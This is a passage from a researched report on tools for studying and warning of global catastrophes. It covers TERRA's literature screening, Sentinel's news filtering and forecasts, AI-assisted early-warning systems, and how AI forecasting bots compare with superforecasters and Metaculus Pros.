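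Researchers have used TERRA. The reprint appears in an anthology on global risk, and the research for another chapter drew on TERRA's database. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used the database in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* to check their finding that the field grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. But for their main analysis, they ran a new search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, which returned 3,437 documents. They called TERRA and other earlier surveys helpful but wanted to see how different research communities had developed, which a list of relevant papers doesn't show.

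Both known uses of TERRA involved people who co-wrote the original paper on it. Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram helped write the 2025 review, and SJ Beard co-edited the anthology. TERRA performs its task tolerably well, and some of its intended users have used it, but neither use is evidence that TERRA changed a grant, a law or a company's plans.

### Language models as screeners

TERRA's network had to learn what "relevant" means from thousands of examples, but a language model can follow instructions written in plain English. A research group that wanted to include research on permanent dictatorships could add a sentence to those instructions instead of asking 51 people to judge the papers again.

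Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, describe earlier results from instructions alone as inconsistent and suspect that a prompt gives a model too little context. They took a small model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and trained it further on a review for which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. The extra training raised its weighted F1 score by 80.79%.

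That sounds like a huge improvement, but the score needs some unpacking. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

TERRA's three settings have F1 scores of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.38 for the relevant papers, and the setting with the highest score misses half of those papers. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant papers, weighted by the number of papers of each kind. When 11% of the papers are relevant, a program that rejects every paper gets a weighted F1 of about 0.84.

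The 80.79% improvement is also relative to a low starting score. The untrained model can't have scored more than about 0.55, because weighted F1 can't exceed 1. The experiment is good evidence that human judgements can greatly improve a small model on the review that supplied them. But a reviewer can't work out from the improvement in weighted F1 how many relevant papers the trained model would miss, which is the figure that matters most in screening.

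Researchers now also study how to evaluate these systems, and *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) gives recommendations for doing so. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares ways of dividing the work between people and language models by the recall they achieve and the labour they require. It also examines whether a model answers consistently, since a language model may accept a paper in one run and reject it in the next. This problem hardly arises with TERRA, because a trained network of its kind normally gives the same abstract the same probability each time. With a language model, a harness could ask three times and keep any paper accepted at least once, which would raise recall but also lengthen the list.

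A conceptually complex review is the right kind of test for existential risk, because even people disagree about half the time on the papers that matter in this field. The title of a review by Lieberum and colleagues, which the 2026 study cites, describes language models as "not yet ready for use" in systematic reviews. CSER sees some evidence that language models could improve precision and recall at the same time, but thinks it may be too soon to adopt them for TERRA.

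CSER is in a good position to find out. By 2018 it had more human judgements than Yamoah and colleagues used, and it could run a language model on papers that several volunteers had already read. The fairest comparison would use papers on which at least three people agreed and report the disputed ones separately. Otherwise a model could lose points because its judgement matched one volunteer's rather than another's.

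### From a list of papers to an answer

After screening, somebody still has to read the chosen papers, extract their findings and work out what they show together. Shackelford and colleagues imagined a "Doomsday Database" that would hold all the available evidence on how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. They admitted that it was difficult to see how to turn a bibliography into such a database, but pointed to a wildlife conservation project that was building something similar for its own field.

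AI research assistants, which search for papers, read them and draft an answer, make such a database easier to imagine. *SciLitBench* (2026) provides a benchmark and design principles for literature reviews that use language models. Testing the whole process matters because errors accumulate. If an assistant finds 95% of the relevant papers, extracts the right finding from 95% of those, and reports 95% of these findings correctly, only about 86% of the evidence reaches the reader intact, and the reader can't tell which findings are wrong or missing. TERRA's mistakes are easier to catch because a person looks at each paper before it enters the bibliography.

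An assistant's summary can also hide how little evidence there is. If ten papers repeat one survey's estimate of extinction risk, TERRA lists all ten, and the assistant may mistakenly report that ten studies agree.

### Tools that check sources

Several of the tools in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* address this problem. Provenance tracing would let readers see where a claim came from and how robust it is, so they could trace the ten papers back to one survey. Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that misrepresent the work they cite. Reliability tracking would show how well someone's past statements on a topic have held up, and warn readers about people with a bad record. In *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) hope that easier checking would lead to an equilibrium that rewards honesty.

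These are designs, and how well they work will depend on how often they raise false alarms. In a made-up example, a report contains 1,000 citations, of which 50 misrepresent their source. A checker that catches 90% of the bad citations and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will flag 45 bad ones and about 48 good ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. An editor might still find a list of 93 citations to check useful, but a public warning beside each one would be unfair to many careful authors.

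Existential risk poses a further difficulty for reliability tracking, because a track record requires claims that prove right or wrong in time to be useful, and claims about extinction don't. A tracker would have to rate experts on nearer questions, such as whether a laboratory would manage a particular experiment by a given year. Accuracy on those questions may be a poor guide to accuracy about a catastrophe. The tracker would also rate someone who had raised five false alarms as unreliable, even if the sixth alarm were real.

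## Scanning the news for signs of catastrophe, as Sentinel does

TERRA finds papers that discuss global catastrophes, but the first sign of a new outbreak or war is more likely to be a news story or a social media post. Sentinel, a small American non-profit, goes through millions of these every week. Its foresight team picks out the worrying ones and publishes forecasts. Sentinel also has a team of reservists who are meant to act when a catastrophe looks likely, but they have done very little so far.

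### From a successful bet to a warning service

In early 2022, the forecasters Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead and made about $19,000 on prediction markets. In Sentinel's history on its website, Sempere writes that they were disappointed because they couldn't help enough people get out of either country. He came to think that nobody may be able to describe a threat years away, but that a good forecaster might see it coming weeks or months beforehand. He revived an abandoned plan for an expensive emergency team called ALERT on a small budget, with its first funding in March 2024.

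Sempere now runs Sentinel with Rai Sur, a software entrepreneur. In *Sentinel*, an appeal for money written under their forum names, rai and NunoSempere (2025) put the group's spending at about $300,000 a year. It employed five part-time forecasters, at least three of them superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. It also had half of an engineer's time and spent about $500 a month on access to AI models and other online services. The two had raised about $700,000 of the $1.6 million they wanted.

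### One week in April 2026

The week's work begins with a program that collects news. As NunoSempere explains in *Eye of Sauron*, its sources include Google News, Wikipedia's current-events page, Chinese military news, announcements of weapons sales and the White House's list of presidential actions. Language models look for events that could kill more than a million people, and for earlier events that might lead to one. The program groups similar items, and a person reviews what is left. The forecasters, one of whom leads the team each week, then discuss the most important items and give probabilities for what might happen next.

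In the week before 20 April 2026, the United States was at war with Iran. It seized an Iranian cargo ship while blockading Iran's ports, and Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, largely closed. The bulletin by Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, included these forecasts:

| Question | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US and Iran still be fighting on 3 November 2026? | 20% | 5–40% |
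| Will ships pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz for more than a month by then? | 55% | 45–64% |
| Will a cyberattack or campaign do over $15 billion of damage by 20 April 2027? | 14% | 5–25% |

The bulletin also gives the forecasters' reasons. They thought President Trump wanted to move on from the war, but also that Middle Eastern conflicts tend to drag on once they have lasted this long. For the cyberattack, they pointed to three computer viruses from the early 2000s that did damage on that scale. They were also worried about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Other questions, such as whether the Democrats would win the Senate (41%), were much further from a global catastrophe.

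A combined forecast can hide strong disagreement. Together, the forecasters gave a 2% chance of an American civil war by 2030 if an agreement between states to elect the president by popular vote takes effect, and 1.6% if it doesn't. But one forecaster thought the agreement would raise the chance from 2.5% to 7%.

The method of combining forecasts also affects the result. For questions that needed more subjective judgment, Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group that Sempere co-founded, used the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If three forecasters say 5%, 20% and 40%, their odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 0.667. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives odds of 0.206, or a probability of about 17%. The ordinary average of the three probabilities is about 22%.

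### Why a person still sorts the alerts

Suppose that 2 million items arrive in a week, about as many as Sentinel's tools handled in 2024, and that only 2 of them are true precursors of a catastrophe. A filter catches 95% of true precursors and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everything else. These are invented figures, and very good ones for a filter. On average it passes:

- 2 × 95% = 1.9 true precursors
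- 1,999,998 × 0.1% ≈ 2,000 false alarms

Only about one flagged item in a thousand is a real warning sign. If Sentinel sent an emergency alert for every flagged item, its readers would get nearly 300 a day and would soon stop reading them. Someone has to discard false alarms such as film plots about deadly viruses, anniversary articles about old epidemics and military exercises that look like mobilisations.

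At a minute per item, checking 2,000 items would take a person 33 hours. Many items are about the same event, so they can be grouped. If each group holds ten items, the person has 200 groups to check, which would take a little over three hours.

A second, more careful model could reduce the pile further. If it kept 95% of the true precursors and rejected 99% of the false alarms, about 1.8 true items and 20 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may well be misled by the same headline. Sentinel uses two stages on Reddit, mostly to save money. A cheap model reads first, and expensive ones only refine the results. Even a shallow pass over 100,000 Reddit forums would cost $50,000 at rai and NunoSempere's estimate of 50 cents each. That would cover more than eight years at the $500 a month they were spending.

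The filter also misses things. With two true precursors a week and a 95% chance of catching each, it would miss at least one in about 10% of weeks. Dozens of outlets will report a big event, so the filter gets many chances to catch it. But it may get only one chance to catch a short report in a local paper about an unusual cluster of deaths, the sort of item that would give the earliest warning.

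These error rates are hard to measure for a real filter. Volunteers could read a random sample of rejected items, as they could with TERRA. But the filter in the example misses only about one true precursor every ten weeks, so they would have to read about 20 million rejected items to expect to find one. They would also have trouble recognising it, because most outbreaks and border clashes subside, including some that may have been worth worrying about.

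### Checking Sentinel's forecasts

Forecasts with dates are easier to check. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, as RANE's *The Weekly Rundown* (2026) reported. Sentinel had been forecasting such an attack for weeks, with forecasts on 26 January in *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026) and on 16 February in a later bulletin.

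| Forecast made | Event | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | US strike on Iran before April | 66% | Yes | 0.12 |
| 26 January | Regime change in Iran before April | 17% | No | 0.03 |
| 16 February | US strike on Iran before April | 48% | Yes | 0.27 |
| 16 February | US strike on Iran before July | 69% | Yes | 0.10 |

The average is 0.13, clearly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But all four forecasts concern the same crisis, so they are only weak evidence of Sentinel's general skill.

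The forecasters' probability of a strike before April fell from 66% to 48% as the war came closer, mostly because less time remained for one to happen. There were 65 days left until April on 26 January and 44 on 16 February. If the risk is the same every day, a 66% chance over 65 days becomes 1 − 0.34^(44/65), or about 52%, over 44 days. So the forecasters had become only slightly less worried, because a second aircraft carrier was on its way but talks with Iran were continuing.

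Others also saw the war coming. The financial news service MNI's *Probability Of US Strike On Iran Spikes Amid Surge Of Military Assets* described the same build-up in February. Someone who followed the markets might have learned just as much without Sentinel. The fairest test would compare Sentinel's forecasts with market prices on the same day.

Sentinel reports a Brier score of 0.1777 across all its forecasts. rai and NunoSempere admit that it's unclear what to compare this with, because they don't select questions for difficulty. A forecaster who always gives the correct probability will score about 0.09 if every event has a 10% chance, and about 0.25 if every event has a 50% chance. A score of 0.1777 would therefore be poor in the first case, and better than anyone could achieve in the long run in the second.

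No independent evaluator seems to have scored Sentinel's forecasts. An outsider could, since the bulletins are public, but most of the questions that resolve quickly are about politics and ordinary wars. Sentinel marked its January bulletin green, the colour for weeks without signs of an approaching global catastrophe, even though it thought a strike on Iran was likely. Good forecasts about Iran are only weak evidence of good judgement about a pandemic.

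### A week's warning and no action

Sentinel's emergency response team had its first real chance to act when Iran attacked Israel. Sentinel's account is undated but probably refers to the April 2024 attack, because it describes a team of nine, and the team had ten members by that August.

On 1 April, an Israeli airstrike on an Iranian diplomatic mission in Damascus killed three Revolutionary Guards generals. Overnight on 13–14 April, Iran retaliated with 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to USIP's *Iran’s Unprecedented Attack on Israel*. Israel said it and its allies had stopped 99% of them. Semafor's *Israel considers response to Iran attack* described the damage as minimal.

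Sentinel had warning a week before the attack and again the day before. Only part of the response team met, during and after the attack, and those who met took no action. Sempere writes that the experience taught them how to bring the team together faster.

The US government also expected an attack and sent more forces, including an extra missile destroyer. Officials on the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Iran's Attacks* (2024) attributed the successful defence to preparation and planning. Sentinel's reservists had no ships and no authority to deploy any. They might have helped people who wanted to leave the region, or prepared for a wider war, but nobody had agreed on such a task beforehand.

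Doing nothing may have been the right choice. The attack did little damage and came nowhere near the million deaths that Sentinel looks out for. But if the reservists could have spent $50,000 on something that would prevent $1 million of harm in an attack, it would have been worth doing at any probability of attack above 5%. If they had no useful action available, a better forecast would not have helped.

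The other problem is that a team may not have enough time to respond. Suppose it gets seven days' warning but needs three days to assemble, two to choose a plan and four to carry it out. It would finish two days late. If it had chosen the plan in advance and could assemble in one day, it would finish two days early. Saving those four days through planning and practice may be easier than getting forecasters to give warning four days earlier.

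Sentinel's founders know this. One of their models is VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that told Americans where to find COVID-19 vaccines when pharmacies were throwing away unused doses. That group had a specific job that nobody else was doing, and it didn't need anyone's permission. In November 2025, rai and NunoSempere proposed four ways to get ready for the next emergency:

- an alert system that records what each volunteer can do ($130,000, including its first year)
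- a head of emergency response ($150,000 a year)
- a fund that could be spent within 24 hours ($100,000)
- three practice drills ($45,000)

Together these would cost $425,000, more than Sentinel's total spending at the time. None of them had funding, and Sentinel had already cut back on response work that year for lack of money. In July 2026, Sentinel still described its response team as "somewhat inactive". It listed its bottlenecks as distribution, people and funding, and said it might want somebody to lead emergency response.

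In Sentinel's estimate of its own value, rai and NunoSempere calculate that with full funding it would lower existential risk by 0.035 percentage points, with a range from 0.004 to 0.11. They concede that this might be too optimistic and that much of Sentinel's impact depends on how people use its forecasts in a large catastrophe. The estimate therefore relies heavily on Sentinel getting people to use its forecasts in such a catastrophe, which it hasn't yet done.

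Sentinel's readers might act instead. Its newsletter had 3,936 subscribers in November 2025, up from 552 a year earlier, and the founders say that people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US government read it. This suggests that some of the people who are meant to act on the forecasts use them, but the founders name no decision that the newsletter changed. A public warning can also do harm, for example by starting a panic.

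### What official warning systems do differently

Governments and aid agencies have been working on the gap between warning and response for much longer. The United Nations wants early-warning systems to protect everybody on Earth by 2027, and it divides each system into four parts. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 324 papers on using AI in these parts for natural hazards such as floods, earthquakes and droughts.

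| Part | Share of papers | Example of AI's role | Sentinel's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk knowledge | 55% | Mapping buildings that a flood could reach | Estimates of which catastrophes are likely |
| Monitoring and forecasting | 38% | Predicting a river's flow seven days ahead | News filter and forecasters |
| Communication | 6% | Translating warnings into local languages | Weekly bulletin and social media |
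| Preparedness and response | 1% | Assessing damage from drone images | Response team |

Official systems have a similar imbalance, at least in research on AI. Only about three of the 324 papers deal with response. The comparison is a little unfair, because response work such as filling sandbags and opening shelters gives machine-learning researchers less to study than river levels do. Even the forecasting research is often far from practical use, since about 79% of the locations in the papers were research case studies and only 21% had a prototype or a working system.

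AI has different weaknesses in each part of a disaster warning system. In risk knowledge, Tiggeloven and colleagues found a severe shortage of data on who is vulnerable, and global population maps undercount rural people, which better analysis won't necessarily fix. In forecasting, bad sensor data can cause false alarms or missed events, and models have few records of the most extreme disasters to learn from. Several working systems already use language models to translate warnings, but adapting messages to people of different ages or with disabilities needs more work. In response planning, a biased algorithm could overlook rural communities and minorities that were missing from its data.

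Official systems have a big advantage over Sentinel because they deal with the same kinds of disaster again and again. A river authority knows which villages flood and can plan the evacuation years ahead. The Red Cross and Red Crescent use forecast-based financing, in which a forecast releases money for help before a disaster strikes. Sentinel could copy this for a familiar danger such as a flu pandemic, but it mostly aims to catch dangers that nobody has planned for. For those, it can prepare people, money and ways to reach them, but not a detailed plan.

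### Machine analysis of public sources

Sentinel's forecasters also try to work out what governments are doing. In the April bulletin, they noted that some Iranian media had criticised the country's foreign minister for giving the impression that the Strait of Hormuz would open. The forecasters took this as a sign of divisions inside Iran, with the Revolutionary Guards wanting a harder line. Analysts call this kind of work open-source intelligence (OSINT) because it uses only public information.

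Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) include a tool that would do such work automatically. A user could click on any reported action or statement and get a short report on the likely motives behind it. The tool would have four components:

1. a database of facts and earlier conclusions about people and organisations
2. an analysis engine that compares a news story with the database and draws new conclusions
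3. a summariser that picks out the most important points
4. connections to other programs, so that people can easily ask questions and share private data if they want to

Forethought suggests starting with one subject, such as geopolitics, and asking experts how they work. An early version might give three possible explanations for an action and the evidence for each. For the Iranian story, it might add the possibility that the newspapers misunderstood the minister, or that Iran staged the quarrel to get better terms. Forethought thinks even this would improve on news coverage that ignores motives. It also proposes a newsletter, which would resemble Sentinel's bulletin but take less human work.

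The biggest limit is that the most important information is often private. Suppose a government closes a virus laboratory and says it is renovating. Before the news, an analyst thought there was a 1% chance of an accident, and she thinks a sudden closure is ten times as likely after an accident as otherwise. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so the chance of an accident is now about 9%, which is enough to justify some questions but far from proof.

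If everybody has a tool that looks for closed laboratories, a government with something to hide will keep its laboratories looking open. A closure then becomes weaker evidence of an accident. If a closure is only twice as likely after an accident as without one, seeing it raises the chance that there was an accident to just 2%. Forethought expects automated analysis to encourage people to reveal information selectively. It still guesses that the tool would do more good than harm, because so much public information goes unused, but it isn't confident and would like somebody to test this.

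False confidence is another danger. A language model can produce a convincing story about why a minister resigned, and public evidence may never show whether the story is true. Forethought suggests building a track record on questions whose answers eventually become public, such as company earnings, and turning explanations into forecasts. If the tool concludes that Iran's leaders are divided, it should also estimate the chance of a public dismissal within three months.

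People could also use the tool to outmanoeuvre others, and those who can afford the most computing power would get the best analysis. Forethought therefore wants such tools to be widely available, but this may make them less effective. Sentinel publishes a version of its program for monitoring Twitter, but cautions that it may not work as well if many people know about it.

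## How well AI systems forecast against skilled people

Sentinel uses AI to sort the news, but people still make its forecasts. Several start-ups and hobbyists have built AI systems that make forecasts themselves. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best of these systems now do about as well as skilled people. Forecasters, some of whom sell forecasts, still disagree about how much the tests of these systems prove.

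### How an AI forecaster answers a question

Suppose a funder asks whether bird flu is about to cause a pandemic. That question is too vague for anyone to score an answer, so the system or its user first makes it precise by asking whether the World Health Organization will declare a global emergency over bird flu before 1 January 2028. The system then breaks this into smaller questions, such as whether the virus has passed between people and how officials reacted to similar outbreaks. It searches for news and data on each one and discards anything old or irrelevant.

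Next it looks for a base rate, such as how often flu has led to a global emergency, and adjusts that rate for recent news. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and AI systems, gives its own simple bots a similar prompt. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

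The harness repeats the work several times, often with models from different companies, because a single run may depend on a misread article. If five runs give 3%, 4%, 4%, 6% and 30%, the average is 9.4% but the median is 4%. Using the median keeps one bad run from distorting the forecast, though it would also discount a run that had found something important. Cassi AI, a British start-up, has another model read the reasoning behind the forecasts and produce the final one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

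### Recalibration by Platt scaling

A system may be wrong in a consistent way. For example, it may be too cautious, so that events it puts at 80% happen 89% of the time. Platt scaling corrects this with a formula:

new odds = B × (old odds)^A

Developers choose A and B so that the corrected forecasts fit past outcomes as closely as possible. If A is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%, and if it is below 1, they move towards it. A value of B below 1 lowers every forecast, which helps a system that expects too much to happen. With A = 1.5 and B = 1, the correction looks like this:

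| Original forecast | Old odds | New odds | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 89% |
| 95% | 19 | 82.8 | 99% |

For the events forecast at 80%, the average Brier score falls from about 0.107 to 0.099. But the formula adjusts every 80% forecast by the same amount, whether it was well researched or careless. Values of A and B that suit elections and oil prices may also be wrong for pandemics.

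### Which parts help

Metaculus has compiled 11 of its own analyses, run between October 2024 and May 2026. In the first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and a bot with one simple prompt and the newest model could finish in the top five. By autumn 2025 nearly all bots used a leading model, and the harness began to determine which ones did best. The top five bots with harnesses beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's scale. Models alone were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a harness added as much as roughly 6 to 12 months of model progress.

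The advantage of using a harness seems to have grown so far, despite Forethought's worry that the next model will make a harness obsolete. Metaculus's best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

The best evidence on how individual parts of a forecasting system affect accuracy comes from tests that change one part and keep the rest the same. Metaculus ran eight models with and without extra reasoning effort, and all eight did better with it, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. Eleven bots that differed only in how they searched got similar scores. In one analysis, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, about as much as leading models were gaining in a year on ForecastBench, a benchmark described below.

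Other findings come from a survey of 39 bot makers after the autumn 2025 tournament. According to Metaculus, 29 of them had won prizes.

| Practice | Prize winners | Non-winners |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of research sources | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Calls to a language model per question | about 28 | 7 |
| Looked up similar questions that had already resolved | 34% | 0% |

The best bots were also more likely to calculate base rates explicitly (40% of the top 15 did, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners). But the survey doesn't show that any of these habits caused the better scores. Developers who check base rates may be more careful about everything else, and when a survey covers many habits, a few will look useful by chance.

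Some winners cap their forecasts, say at 97%. This makes sense because Metaculus's scores depend on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A bot that answers 99.9% instead of 97% gains about 3 points if it is right and loses about 340 if it is wrong, so the extra confidence raises its average score only if it is wrong less than 1% of the time. Bots do make such mistakes, for instance by treating an open question as already settled. However, a bot that never goes below 3% can't be used to estimate a one-in-a-thousand risk.

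Asking a model to play several characters helped little or not at all in small experiments. The number of hours people spent on their bots didn't predict success, although those who didn't win tended to have spent very little time.

### ForecastBench and its superforecasters

ForecastBench asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, includes two kinds of questions in each round. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment in some ways, because computers have an obvious advantage at looking up data.

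ForecastBench compares AI systems with 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. The newest AI systems have answered none of these questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for differences in question difficulty to compare the two groups.

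For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Suppose an AI system scores 0.06 on easier questions where the market scores 0.05. Its adjusted score is +0.01, so it ranks below the superforecasters even though its raw score is better.

Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still 0.017 Brier points ahead overall. The institute expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a range of January 2026 to November 2027. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters'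 predictions, reports these figures in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters:

| Developer | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two systems) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they say that two things differ. A high value doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate. If a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, the p-value is 0.38, the chance of getting at least six heads from a fair coin, but ten tosses are too few to show that the coin is fair.

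Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute warned that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age and that further questions could change the ranking. It said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Teams of bots against teams of professionals

Metaculus compares AI bots with skilled people more directly in its tournament series, FutureEval. It pays ten people with excellent records on its platform, whom it calls Pros, to answer some of the same questions as the bots. In spring 2026, the Pros and bots shared 99 questions. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so lucky answers to the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

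The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots say 70%, the Pros say 80% and the event happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't happen, they score +41, because they gave "no" a 30% chance and the Pros gave it only 20%.

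| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 | No |

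The newest result, for summer 2026, comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it, while a score of −0.26 means they gave it more than 99%. The Pros were therefore well ahead through the second quarter of 2025, but by summer 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from chance. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models with a standard prompt, which are weaker than the bots on the team, would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

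In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though Metaculus cautions that these samples are small.

Individual Pros also still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and in summer four Pros did. Bots probably gain more than Pros from being combined into teams, because different people build them and they make different mistakes, whereas the Pros have already read each other's arguments. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and the team of ten bots scored −1.25. Bigger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.

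### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also holds a cup that anybody can enter. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. Entrants forecast, among other things, the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. According to the Hindustan Times, he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

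The win is compatible with the Pros' narrow lead that summer because the two contests measure different things. The team comparison tests whether ten selected bots together are more accurate than ten selected people on the same questions at the same moment. An entrant's rank in the cup depends on who else enters, how many questions the entrant answers, how early the entrant gets close to the right answer, and luck. The people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

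High finishes by bots are stronger evidence that they forecast better than people when they face more serious human competitors. Suppose 20 bots and 480 people enter, all equally skilled. The chance that bots take at least three of the top five places is about 1 in 1,900, so such a result would be strong evidence that the bots are better. But in the summer 2025 cup, only 51 of 551 entrants forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. With 20 bots and only 50 serious human competitors of equal skill, the chance rises to about 1 in 7.

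Participation also affects ranks in Metaculus's other tournaments. In the spring ranking that combined Pros and bots, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, a higher average than half of the Pros had. It came 15th because Metaculus ranks by total points and the bot had answered only 71 of the 99 questions. People can also lose points by missing questions while on holiday, whereas a bot can run every night.

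The Metaculus cup is still a useful sign of progress. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks AI is close to human performance, which he didn't think a year earlier. He is a forecaster, though he also works with Preseen, one of the start-ups. The current cup ends on 1 January 2027.

### Whether the superforecasters had a fair chance

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the criticism is fair. In experiments by the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the company, teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

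Human forecasters may also have improved since 2024 because they can now use AI. In an experiment with 991 participants cited by Metaculus, an assistant based on the older model GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. A superforecaster using a 2026 model might do better than the baseline suggests.

The questions may favour AI as well. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters couldn't do. It also doubts that some market questions need judgment, such as one asking whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

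A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute announcement made the opposite complaint, that ForecastBench is unfair to AI because it compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Metaculus's comparison avoids most of these problems. It uses current Pros, who can talk to each other and who answer the same questions as the bots. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that Pros led "by a large margin", which was true of the results published by then. But *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published on 2 September, reported the spring result, in which the large margin had disappeared. However, the Pros aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters, and they had only three days per question, so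 they couldn't revise their forecasts over months.

The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would update the old baseline. It seems to have published no results by early December. Good Judgment fears that the baseline from another one-off round would also become outdated, and would prefer a continuing contest with updates and with questions from real decision-makers.

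### Whether the systems only copy the market

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If an AI system merely repeats the price, its forecast gives a funder no information they couldn't look up for free.

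Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the price. The benchmark's index gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 50%.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

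The ordinary models had access to the market price but scored worse than they would have by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly below the market, and none scored significantly above it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

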